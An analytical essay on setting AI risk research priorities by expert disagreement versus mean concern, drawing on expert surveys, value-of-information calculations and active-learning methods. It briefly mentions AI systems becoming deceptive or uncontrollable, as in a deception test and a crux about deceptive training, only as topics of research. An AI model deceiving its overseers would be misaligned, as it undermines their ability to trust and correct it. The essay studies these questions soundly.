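# Expert Disagreement as a Guide to AI Risk Research Priorities

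## What would it mean to set research priorities by expert disagreement?

Setting research priorities by expert disagreement means looking at how far apart experts' answers are and first funding research on the questions that divide them. Funders cannot pay for research on every way AI could do harm, from fraud and discrimination to systems that pursue goals nobody intended. This research includes alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The worst outcomes have not happened, so there is no record of how often they occur, and funders rely on what experts think. Usually they average the experts' answers and give priority to the risk with the highest average.

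Ten experts rate two hypothetical risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). All ten give risk A a 4. Five give risk B a 5, and the other five give it a 1. Which risk should get the next research grant?

Mean concern is the average rating or probability that a group of experts gives a risk. It is 4 for A and 3 for B. Dispersion is how far apart the experts' answers to one question are. A common measure is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is 0 for A and 2 for B. A funder would pick A by mean concern but B by dispersion, and there is a case for each. None of the ten experts gives B a 3. Some of them are badly wrong about it, and a study that showed which ones could be very valuable. But everyone agrees that A is serious, and their agreement does not reduce the risk.

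### How researchers collect expert opinion

In a survey, researchers put the same questions to many experts, who answer separately and usually once. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk. While 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about it, the respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Majority agreement on one question can hide a split like this. Survey answers also don't show whether two experts who answer differently disagree about the world or just interpret the question differently.

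A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They argue that anonymity reduces the influence of status and conformity, so experts reveal real disagreements, and that the chance to revise removes disagreement caused by misunderstood definitions. A spread of answers that remains after three rounds is therefore better evidence of a real dispute than a spread in a one-off survey.

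In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Entrants often include superforecasters, generalists who were highly accurate in earlier tournaments. Scoring gives people a reason to be careful, but it only works on questions that get an answer. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, a forecast that nobody will be able to score for decades.

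People who disagree can also work together in an adversarial collaboration, where they agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. To do this, they look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group concerned about AI and a group of sceptics. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group's top cruxes tended to be about alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI. Funders can use a survey to measure how far apart people are, but cruxes also help them choose which questions to research.

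### Ordinary practice

Risk managers normally start from how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Organisations that follow NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. The simplest method is to multiply probability by harm. A 10% chance of 100 units of harm then counts as 10 and a 1% chance of 500 units counts as 5, so the first risk gets priority.

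Saeri and colleagues describe ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, in the same terms: rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. The text that ISO (2018), the International Organization for Standardization, published is looser than that. It contains no ranking formula, and organisations set their own criteria. Likelihood and consequences stand at the head of a list of factors for analysts to consider, alongside volatility and levels of confidence. ISO also wants analysts to document any "divergence of opinions" and to tell decision makers about it, and it counts further analysis among the things an organisation may decide on after evaluating a risk. Disagreement therefore already has a place in the standard, as a caution attached to an estimate and a possible reason to study a risk further. It has no place as a way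 of ordering risks. (The 2018 text is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision.)

Most published priority lists for AI do not put expert disagreement first. Saeri and colleagues ordered their 24 risks by mean severity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is even further from that approach, because it aimed at "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Song, Xue and colleagues circulated a draft research agenda at a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries and revised it over several rounds of comments.

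### Three versions of the proposal

People who favor setting research priorities by expert disagreement can mean quite different things by it, and an objection to one version may not apply to another.

The boldest version, replacement, ranks risks by the dispersion of expert ratings alone and ignores mean concern. A risk that every expert rates 5 would then tie for last place with a risk that every expert rates 1, because both have a dispersion of zero. The rating scale also limits the dispersion of risks with high mean ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, a risk with mean m can have a standard deviation of at most √((5 − m)(m − 1)), which is 2 when the mean is 3, about 1.3 when the mean is 4.5, and 0 when the mean is 5. Replacement therefore puts the most feared risks at a disadvantage, whether or not the experts are right to fear them.

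A much more modest version still ranks risks by mean concern and uses dispersion only to break ties between risks that experts find about equally worrying. A and B are a full point apart, so a funder who uses the tie-break still picks A. In the Delphi study, however, the experts gave "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" (a race in which developers release unsafe systems) the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5. A funder could then favour whichever of the two divided the experts more, but could also compare how likely they are to cause catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues asked for the likelihood of such harm within five years, for example more than a million deaths, and the average answers were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these estimates don't decisively break the tie either, but many funders would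 consider them before a standard deviation.

The remaining version uses mean concern to choose risks for protective action, such as safeguards, rules and emergency plans, and disagreement to choose questions for study. A gets money for protection, because nobody doubts that it needs some, and B gets a study of whether it is a catastrophe or a false alarm. This is the most attractive version, and ISO's option of further analysis leaves room for it. But a study is worth funding only if its answer could change what someone does. A question's value of information is the amount by which a decision is expected to improve if the question is answered first. This version also departs from current advice more than it may seem to, because NIST has organisations begin even their measurement work with the most significant risks, so the size of a risk guides study as well as protection.

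Much alignment research doesn't fit neatly into either half of this division of labour. For example, a team that builds a test for deception in AI systems is both studying how common deception is and building a safeguard, so it is unclear how a funder should apply the division to its work.

### Where the idea comes from

No author seems to have argued in print for ranking AI risks by the spread of expert opinion alone. The proposal draws on related ideas, the closest of which concerns research grants in general. Jonathan Linton, a management scholar at Sheffield University, argues that funders waste information when they rank applications by reviewers' average scores. In his example from cancer research, one school holds that tumours stimulate the growth of blood vessels, and another holds that tumours themselves form a substitute for vessels. On a panel balanced between the two, each school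 marks down the other's proposals, so every proposal on the subject gets a middling average and the money goes to something less contentious. Linton thinks funders should instead treat a wide spread of scores as "identifying a disagreement worthy of resolution". He would keep the average but borrow from the pricing of stock options, where volatility adds value because the holder can gain from a large rise without having to bear a large fall.

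Some scientists also prefer disputed projects. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, showed biomedical researchers real project abstracts with randomly assigned review scores and had them rank the projects for funding. On a nine-point scale, participants would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower in return for one extra unit of variance (the square of the standard deviation). When the two invented risks are rescaled to nine points, A averages 7 and B averages 5 with a variance of 16. At the participants' rate, B's variance is worth 1.6 points, which raises B to 6.6, still below A's 7. This calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that the rate holds for so extreme a split and treats a worry about a risk like a vote for a project. But it suggests that people who value disagreement may value it much less than replacement would require.

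*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) examined 227 funded biomedical applications. Those with better average scores later received more citations, but neither the standard deviation nor the range of the scores made any visible difference. This is evidence against Linton's approach, though limited, because the sample held only applications that had won funding on their averages. Most of the disagreement in it came from a harsh reviewer on an otherwise friendly panel. The sample would not include a proposal with one passionate supporter and nine doubters, which would not have been funded but which a rule like Linton's might rescue.

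### Disagreement about risks and disagreement about research

Linton's reviewers disagreed about research proposals, whereas the experts who rated A and B disagreed about a danger. Experts can easily disagree about a danger but agree on what research to do, or the reverse. All ten experts, including the five who think B poses no danger, might agree that a cheap experiment would show whether AI systems can do what B requires. Or all ten might rate A a 4, but half might think the way to deal with it is to study the inner workings of AI models, while the other half think that line of work is hopeless.

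A survey about one kind of disagreement therefore cannot substitute for a survey about the other. The Singapore document is a consensus about what to work on, and its contributors did not need to agree on how likely disaster is. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) likewise had 53 experts rate areas of research, so the spread in the ratings reflects disagreement about what would help.

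A single standard deviation does not distinguish disagreement about a project's methods from disagreement about its goals. Barnett and colleagues point out that reviewers who disagree about methods may have spotted a study that will not work, while those who disagree about goals may differ about how much the project could achieve. They expect high returns, if there are any, to come from projects whose goals are disputed.

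### What would have to be true

To see what dispersion would have to predict, it helps to start from a common way of comparing problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by a group that gives career advice, uses scale, neglectedness and solvability, plus a person's own fit for the work. The first three usually go by the names importance, neglectedness and tractability. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, credits the framework to Holden Karnofsky around 2013 and a quantitative version to Owen Cotton-Barratt in late 2014. Cotton-Barratt's version is a product of three ratios:

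good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three ratios are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and their middle terms cancel when multiplied. Suppose that, for each of two problems, solving 1% does 50 units of good and a 1% increase in resources solves 0.2%. The first problem receives $10 million a year and the second receives $100 million. An extra $1 million increases the first budget by 10% and the second by 1%, so it does 100 units of good if spent on the first problem and 10 if spent on the second.

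Looser definitions are more useful for reading surveys. Importance is how much harm solving a problem would avert. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work or money would produce, and neglectedness is how little work or money a problem receives relative to its importance. Defined this way, the three should not be multiplied together, because tractability already reflects how crowded a field is. Neglectedness is instead a reason to expect that extra money will produce a lot of progress.

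None of these definitions includes dispersion in expert opinion. Apart from the value of settling a question before acting, dispersion can help a funder only as a sign of something else, which leaves two empirical claims to test.

One claim is that dispersion predicts neglectedness, meaning that the risks that divide experts receive less work than their importance deserves. Linton's story about averages gives a reason to believe this, since disputed topics may keep falling just below the funding line. But public disagreement can also attract money and ambitious people. The claim is also awkward because neglectedness is relative to importance, which is what the experts dispute. A budget of $1 million for B is far too little if B deserves a 5, but may be too much if it deserves a 1.

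The other claim is that questions experts disagree about are more tractable, so an extra dollar spent on them buys more progress. Experts may disagree because nobody has yet run a fairly simple experiment. But they may equally well disagree because the question is very hard and years of work have failed to settle it, in which case their disagreement would be a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

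## When is settling a disagreement worth more than studying the greatest worry?

A funder could gain by settling a disagreement before acting, even if the spread of expert opinion were no guide to neglectedness or tractability. The gain depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from the disagreement and on whether the rival answers call for different actions. A funder can't determine either from a standard deviation alone.

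### Doubt and disagreement

Suppose that several experts each give a probability p for the same yes-or-no event, such as an AI system causing a major blackout within ten years. Their pooled probability, p̄, is the simple average. Count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. For anyone who believes the pooled probability, this number has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄), which is zero when the outcome is certain and peaks at 0.25 when p̄ is 50%. It splits exactly into two parts:

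p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) is p̄ minus the average of p², and the variance of p is the average of p² minus p̄². When we add them, the average of p² cancels, leaving p̄ − p̄², which equals p̄(1 − p̄).

The average of p(1 − p) measures the experts' individual doubt, and the variance of p measures their disagreement. If one expert says 1% and another says 99%, each is nearly certain, so their average doubt is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Each is 49 points from the pooled 50%, so their disagreement is 0.49² = 0.2401, and the total is 0.25. A panel whose members all say 50% has the same total, but all of it is doubt. A funder who sees only the pooled probability cannot tell the two panels apart.

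A large disagreement can still account for a small share of the total variance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned and sceptical groups gave median probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, more than a 160-fold difference. If we treat the medians as two experts' forecasts, the pooled probability is 10.06% and the total variance is 0.1006 × 0.8994 = 0.0905. Each median is 9.94 percentage points from the average, so the disagreement contributes 0.0994² = 0.0099, or about 11% of the total. Nearly all the rest comes from the concerned group's own uncertainty. That uncertainty would remain even if a study proved them right, because the chance of catastrophe would still be only one in five.

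Research can reduce more than the disagreement, because the other part can include ignorance as well as chance. If someone tosses a coin and hides it under a cup, everyone will say 50% for heads. Nobody disagrees, but lifting the cup removes all the uncertainty. Experts may agree on 10% because the event is a matter of luck or because they are all equally ignorant, and the formula gives the same result either way. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a similar point about machine learning, where researchers often use a split like this one to estimate how much uncertainty more data would remove, and the estimate can be highly inaccurate.

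The variance does exactly measure the benefit of averaging. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which concerns forecasts of El Niño by groups of neural networks, notes that the disagreement within a group equals the improvement of the pooled forecast over the average member. This improvement is measured with the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and what happened. If two experts give forecasts of 1% and 99%, one will be off by 0.99 and the other by 0.01, so their average score is (0.9801 + 0.0001) ÷ 2 = 0.4901. The pooled forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, a gain of 0.2401, which equals the variance of the two forecasts. Wide disagreement is therefore always a good reason to average, which costs nothing, but whether it also justifies paying for a study is a separate question.

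The 11% figure also depends on using variance to measure uncertainty. Another common measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no event is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits and runs from 0 for a certainty to 1 for an even chance. Entropy splits into doubt and disagreement in the same way, but disagreement makes up about 22% of the total for the same two medians. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that the right measure depends on the decision at hand and the consequences of a mistake. Variance suits someone who must name a number and is penalized by the squared error, while entropy suits someone who must state probabilities and is penalized by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A funder's mistakes are paying for safeguards that nobody needed and failing to fund ones that would have prevented disasters, so the calculation should use the losses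 from those mistakes instead of either penalty.

### What an answer is worth

The expected value of perfect information is how much better a decision should turn out if the decision-maker learns the truth before choosing. In *Which uncertainty?* (2011), Runge, Converse and Lyons write it as

EVPI = Eₛ[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ Eₛ[U(a, s)]

Here a is an action, s is a possible state of the world, and U(a, s) is how well the action turns out in that state. Eₛ is the probability-weighted average over states, and maxₐ means choosing the best action. The left-hand term describes someone who learns the state before acting, and the right-hand term describes someone who must act before learning it. If the same action is best in every state, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing, even if it is surprising.

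Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and fully averts a loss of 100. Without it, the expected loss is 100 times the probability that the loss occurs, so the safeguard is worth buying if that probability is above 10%. At exactly 10%, buying it and going without it have the same expected cost.

In case 1, one expert puts the probability of the event at 1% and the other at 19%. The pooled probability is 10%, so the expected cost is 10 with or without the safeguard. A funder with perfect information would buy the safeguard only if the event were going to happen, which has a 10% chance. The expected cost would then fall to 10% × 10 = 1, so perfect information is worth 10 − 1 = 9.

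A real study might show which expert is right, though it would not reveal the future. An expert is right here if they give the probability that a well-informed person would give, and each expert is equally likely to be right. If the low expert is right, the funder skips the safeguard and faces an expected loss of 1. If the high expert is right, the funder buys it for 10. The average is 5.5, so learning which expert is right is worth 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

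In case 2 the experts say 30% and 90%, and in case 3 they all say 10%. The same steps give these results:

| | Case 1: 1% and 19% | Case 2: 30% and 90% | Case 3: all 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probability | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Standard deviation | 9 points | 30 points | 0 points |
| Expected cost of the best choice now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected cost with perfect information | 10% × 10 = 1 | 60% × 10 = 6 | 10% × 10 = 1 |
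| **Value of perfect information** | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Expected cost after learning which expert is right | (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 | (10 + 10) ÷ 2 = 10 | 10 |
| **Value of learning which expert is right** | 10 − 5.5 = 4.5 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Settling a disagreement is valuable when the experts' answers fall on both sides of a decision threshold. Case 2 is the least valuable of the three questions to study, because even the optimist thinks the safeguard is a bargain, so the funder should just buy it. Yet a funder who studies either the greatest worry or the greatest dispute would choose case 2, since it has the highest mean concern and by far the widest disagreement. In case 1 the experts are much closer together, but one of them would buy the safeguard and the other would not.

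Case 3 shows a problem with using dispersion to choose what to study. There is no disagreement to settle, but perfect information is worth 9, as much as in case 1 and more than in case 2. If the experts all say 10% because nobody has lifted the cup, studying the event itself might be an excellent use of money, but we would never choose that study based on dispersion.

The threshold for buying a safeguard matters more than the disagreement's share of the uncertainty. The earlier medians of 20% and 0.12%, used here purely as numbers, average 10.06%, which is just high enough to justify buying the same safeguard for 10. If the sceptics turned out to be right, the funder would skip it and face an expected loss of 0.12, so learning which group is right cuts the average cost from 10 to (10 + 0.12) ÷ 2 = 5.06. That knowledge is worth 4.94, or 55% of the value of perfect information (8.99), even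 though the disagreement is only 11% of the variance. With the same disagreement, it would be worth nothing if the safeguard cost 25, because neither group would buy it, or 0.1, because both would.

### Studies that might not settle it

Even when experts fall on opposite sides of the threshold, a study is worth buying only if it is accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose the experts say 1% and 29%. The pooled probability is 15%, so the funder would buy the safeguard, and learning for certain which expert is right is worth 4.5, as in case 1. Now suppose a study identifies the right expert only 60% of the time. A result in favour of the low expert brings the probability down to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 29% = 12.2%. This is still above 10%, so the funder would buy the safeguard whatever the result, and the money spent on the study would be wasted. If the study is right 80% of the time, a result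 in favour of the low expert brings the probability down to 6.6%. The funder would then skip the safeguard, and the average cost would be (6.6 + 10) ÷ 2 = 8.3. This study is worth 10 − 8.3 = 1.7, so the funder should buy it only if it costs less than that, including the cost of any delay.

Analysts call this smaller figure the expected value of sample information. It cannot exceed the value of perfect information, so if even the full truth would be worth little, no study is worth paying for. Both figures are averages, so they don't show how likely a study is to yield nothing. In *Beyond expected values*, Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a plan to test for disease at a site where conservationists might release frogs. The test should add about 10 frogs to the population on average, but it has a 40% risk of adding none. They also reanalysed a trial release of turtles, which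 should raise survival by only 3% but has a 94% chance of improving the later, larger release. A cautious funder might well prefer the turtle trial's odds.

More of the same evidence may also be useless. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) gives an example in which a hidden coin fixes the outcome in setting 1 but has no effect in setting 0, and all the data come from setting 0. However much of this data a researcher collects, the outcome in setting 1 stays an even chance, though a single observation there would settle it. Whether research can reduce an uncertainty therefore depends on what kind of data the researcher can get. If two experts disagree about how AI systems will behave once they are much more capable, a thousand more tests on weak systems may not narrow their disagreement at all.

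All these values also depend on how much weight the funder gives each expert. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, stress that the expected value of information depends on the probabilities a person starts with. In case 1, suppose the funder thinks the low expert is 90% likely to be right. The pooled probability falls to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 19% = 2.8%, and the funder skips the safeguard at an expected loss of 2.8. Learning which expert is right cuts the expected loss to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, so it is worth 0.9 instead of 4.5, even though the experts disagree as much as before.

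### A worked case with real experts

Runge and colleagues ran the full calculation with a panel of ten crane experts. Conservationists had been releasing captive-bred whooping cranes in the eastern United States since 2001, but the birds kept abandoning their nests. Of 41 nests with eggs, three hatched chicks and one produced a bird that survived to fly. At a workshop in 2009, the experts listed 34 possible explanations, narrowed them to eight, and divided points among them according to how likely each seemed. They then predicted how well seven management strategies would work if each explanation were true.

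The best strategy, averaged over the explanations, was to restore meadows so that the birds had more food. It scored 0.590 on a scale from 0 to 1. With perfect information about the cause, the expected score would rise to 0.707. The difference, 0.117, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

The value of testing each explanation bore little relation to its weight:

| Explanation | Weight | Score of restoring meadows if true | Best available score if true | Share of EVPI |
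|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies drive birds off nests | 29.1% | 0.373 | 0.589 | 54% |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | 0.992 | 0.992 | under 1% |
| People disturb the birds | 10.0% | 0.363 | 0.740 | 32% |
| Staff remove eggs too soon | 4.4% | 0.436 | 0.662 | 8% |

The shares can be calculated from the other columns. If black flies are the problem, a better choice would add 0.589 − 0.373 = 0.216. Multiplying that by the 29.1% chance that they are gives 0.063, or 54% of the total EVPI of 0.117. Food shortage was the second most likely explanation and, measured by p(1 − p), about twice as uncertain as human disturbance (0.176 against 0.090). But the refuge would restore meadows whether or not food was the problem, so finding out would gain almost nothing. For the separate goal of attracting more breeding pairs, restoring meadows was best under all eight explanations, so the EVPI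 was exactly zero.

Runge and colleagues also asked which strategy the refuge would learn most from by trying it and watching the results. The answer was killing the flies if measurements were very precise, which would capture more than 60% of the EVPI, and leaving the eggs alone if they were less precise. The refuge would learn little from restoring meadows, the strategy that looked best for the birds. This supports the version of the proposal that uses separate rules for protection and study, because the best strategy for protection can differ from the best one for learning. It doesn't support using dispersion as the rule for study, because the calculation used averages of the ten experts' weights and predictions and didn't include how far apart the experts were.

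### The precedent in machine learning

Computer scientists have deliberately looked for disagreement since the early 1990s. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, since labels are expensive. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) trained several models on the same examples, then asked for the label of a new example that split the models evenly between two classes. They called this the "principle of maximal disagreement". After adding the new label, they retrained the models and repeated the process.

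A guessing game shows why this works. Someone thinks of a number between 0 and 1, and a player names numbers and hears whether each is too high or too low. The committee consists of guesses picked at random from the range that is still possible. A question that splits a large committee evenly lies near the middle of that range, so either answer rules out about half of what remains, which is one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. After ten such questions, the range is less than a thousandth of its original length. If the player names numbers at random, ten questions leave about a sixth of it on average, because most of the numbers fall outside the range and the player already knows the answer. Seung and colleagues found the same pattern with a simple neural network: the error fell exponentially with disputed examples and much more slowly with random ones. *Information,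 Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proved that even a committee of two brings exponential improvement, provided each question yields at least some minimum amount of information.

These results assume that every label is correct, that one of the available models is exactly true, and that the committee is a random sample of the models that fit the data so far. Under these conditions, the share of the committee that votes yes is an unbiased estimate of the probability that the answer is yes, which is the only reason an even vote is informative.

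Votes cause trouble when the labels are noisy. Two models at 49% and 51% split the vote just as evenly as two models at 1% and 99%, but the first pair don't really disagree. They both think the example is a toss-up, and its label would tell them next to nothing. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, replaced the vote with a score that takes confidence into account. The method is known as BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and its score is

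BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

This is the disagreement part of the entropy split. The models at 1% and 99% score 0.92 bits, and those at 49% and 51% score 0.0003. A group of models that all predict 50% scores zero, whereas a method that looked only at total uncertainty would rank that example first. Houlsby and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a block of noisy examples on the border between two classes. Query by committee and the total-uncertainty method both did badly there. Averaged across all their classification datasets, every rival method needed more labels than BALD to reach the same accuracy, though query by committee was often close.

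This is a reason for surveys of experts to ask about probabilities and confidence as well as yes-or-no opinions. A panel that splits five to five on whether a risk is serious may consist of two convinced camps or ten people who can't decide.

### Disputed and useless

BALD accounts for noise, but not for how the answers will be used. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simple artificial task. When BALD could choose from 100,000 unlabelled examples, it did much worse than picking at random, and its results got worse as the collection grew. Models tend to disagree most about strange examples, unlike anything in their training data, and a larger collection contains more of these. The paper also proves that a learner can gain unlimited information about a model while learning almost nothing about the predictions that matter.

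Other researchers have found the same problem. *Prioritized training on points that are learnable* (2021) reports that when 20% of the data was pure static, BALD selected the static more often than the paper's own method did. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a wide range of active learning methods on questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets, and none beat random selection. The methods kept choosing groups of questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it. When the researchers removed these questions, active learning worked much better.

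Karamcheti and colleagues' result is a warning about tractability, since the questions that attracted attention were those where labels helped least. Bickford Smith and colleagues' result is closer to case 2 of the safeguard example, because a label would reduce a real disagreement without changing anything that matters. Their remedy is to score each example by how much its label should improve the predictions people want. This score beat or matched BALD across their tests, and its lead was largest when most of the collection was irrelevant. It helped because it tied the choice back to its purpose, much as the safeguard's cost did. A funder who copies only active learning's focus on disagreement would be copying the part that researchers in the field have had to correct.

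### Experts are not a random committee

Even the corrected method relies on a committee that fairly represents the views that fit the evidence. Human experts aren't a random sample of those views. They choose their field, learn from each other and read many of the same papers, and then a researcher decides whom to invite. If five of ten experts doubt a risk, it doesn't follow that there is a 50% chance that the doubters are right. Inviting different experts could change the pooled probability and the dispersion, even with the same evidence.

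Disagreement among experts understates their uncertainty when some of that uncertainty is shared. Economists have studied this problem in surveys of professional forecasters, where disagreement is a common stand-in for uncertainty. *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* breaks the uncertainty of a forecast into the disagreement among forecasters plus the variability they expect from future shocks that will affect them all. Disagreement leaves out the second part, and how much this matters depends on how stable conditions are and how far ahead the forecast looks. By those criteria, forecasts about AI over several decades are among those where agreement is the least reliable sign of confidence.

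Committees of AI models can have the same weakness. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict how a block moves when a robot pushes it, and then made the floor slippery. The models' typical error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while their disagreement fell to 0.77 times. None of them used the block's response to earlier pushes, so none detected the change. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied committee to help, because every member would have the same blind spot. Young proves a related result: under some kinds of training, disagreement among models shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty doesn't change. In the safeguard example, two experts' estimates of 1% and 3% are both below the threshold, so settling their dispute seems worthless. If both have overlooked the same danger and the true figure is 19%, the funder will wrongly go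 without the safeguard, and no analysis of their disagreement will reveal the mistake.

Human disagreement can also exceed any real dispute about the facts. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) lists several reasons why forecasters disagree, including different information, different readings of the same information and different views of which errors are worse. Surveys that ask economists for a single figure usually don't specify whether to give the mean, the median or the most likely value, so two people with identical beliefs can give different numbers. A rating of AI risk from 1 to 5 leaves at least as much room for this, and studying the facts would not close such a gap.

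The committee in active learning has another advantage, because a person can label each disputed example and the models accept the label. Nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but researchers can look for cruxes that they can settle soon, such as whether a particular kind of training makes models deceptive. To find these cruxes, they need to know why the experts disagree, and unlike the committee's models, experts can explain their reasons.

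## How much do experts disagree about AI risks, and how should that be measured?

Experts disagree much more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe than about whether it will do substantial harm. In the Delphi study of 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues found that typical severity scores cluster in the middle of the scale, while experts "diverge sharply" on the chance of the worst outcomes. A funder who wants to rank risks by disagreement has to choose a measure first, because different measures give different rankings.

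### Earlier surveys

Most earlier surveys asked about AI as a whole. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Others were asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The outcome can't be more likely to result from one AI-related cause than from any AI-related cause, so the wording probably affected the answers.

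In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios, such as war or misuse, had been responsible. The 75 who replied disagreed considerably, and most were very unsure of their own answers. Saeri and colleagues extended the comparison to 24 risks, most of which could do great harm without threatening humanity's survival. Newer projects, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, question the same experts repeatedly.

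### What the Delphi study measured

The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of specialists ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years if nobody added new safeguards. "Substantial" harm, the third level, includes 1 to 99 casualties or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion. The scale also covers less tangible harms, such as damage to privacy and democracy. If a risk could do several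 types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online chart from the research group behind the study.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* turns these points into a score from 1 to 5 by multiplying each level by its probability and adding up the results. For example, a risk with a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5 scores 2.55.

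This score can hide a large disagreement. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on level 3, and another puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5. Both score 3, so the standard deviation of their scores is zero. But the first expert gives catastrophe no chance, and the second gives it a 50% chance. For a funder worried about catastrophes, the spread of the catastrophe probabilities is more useful than the spread of the scores.

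### Ranking the same risks by mean and by spread

Saeri and colleagues report means with 95% intervals instead of standard deviations, but the intervals allow a rough estimate. A 95% interval for a mean is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of experts. For weapons and cyberattacks, the interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, a width of 12.4 points, and 84 experts claimed expertise. The standard deviation is therefore about 12.4 ÷ 3.92 × √84 = 29 points. The same calculation for the five risks with the highest mean severity gives these results:

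| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean probability of catastrophe | Estimated standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Disagreement's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 27 points | 1.2 | 42% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 20 points | 1.2 | 29% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 29 points | 1.4 | 51% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 29 points | 1.6 | 57% |
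| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 20 points | 1.5 | 35% |

The last column shows the variance of the experts' probabilities divided by the total variance, p̄(1 − p̄). All the estimates assume that everyone who claimed expertise in a risk also rated it. If some didn't, the true standard deviations are smaller. The estimates could also easily be off by several points, so the gap between 27 and 29 means little.

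Even so, the disagreement is very large. If three quarters of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the rest put it at 70%, the panel's figures would roughly match those for weapons and cyberattacks. Disagreement accounts for about half of the total variance here, compared with 11% for the median forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

The five risks have nearly the same mean severity, with only 0.05 between the first and the fifth. They differ more clearly in spread, but their order depends on the measure. False information has the lowest standard deviation, just below competitive dynamics, but the second-highest spread relative to its mean. Power centralization ranks first or ties for first on every measure of spread, though it ranks only third by mean probability of catastrophe.

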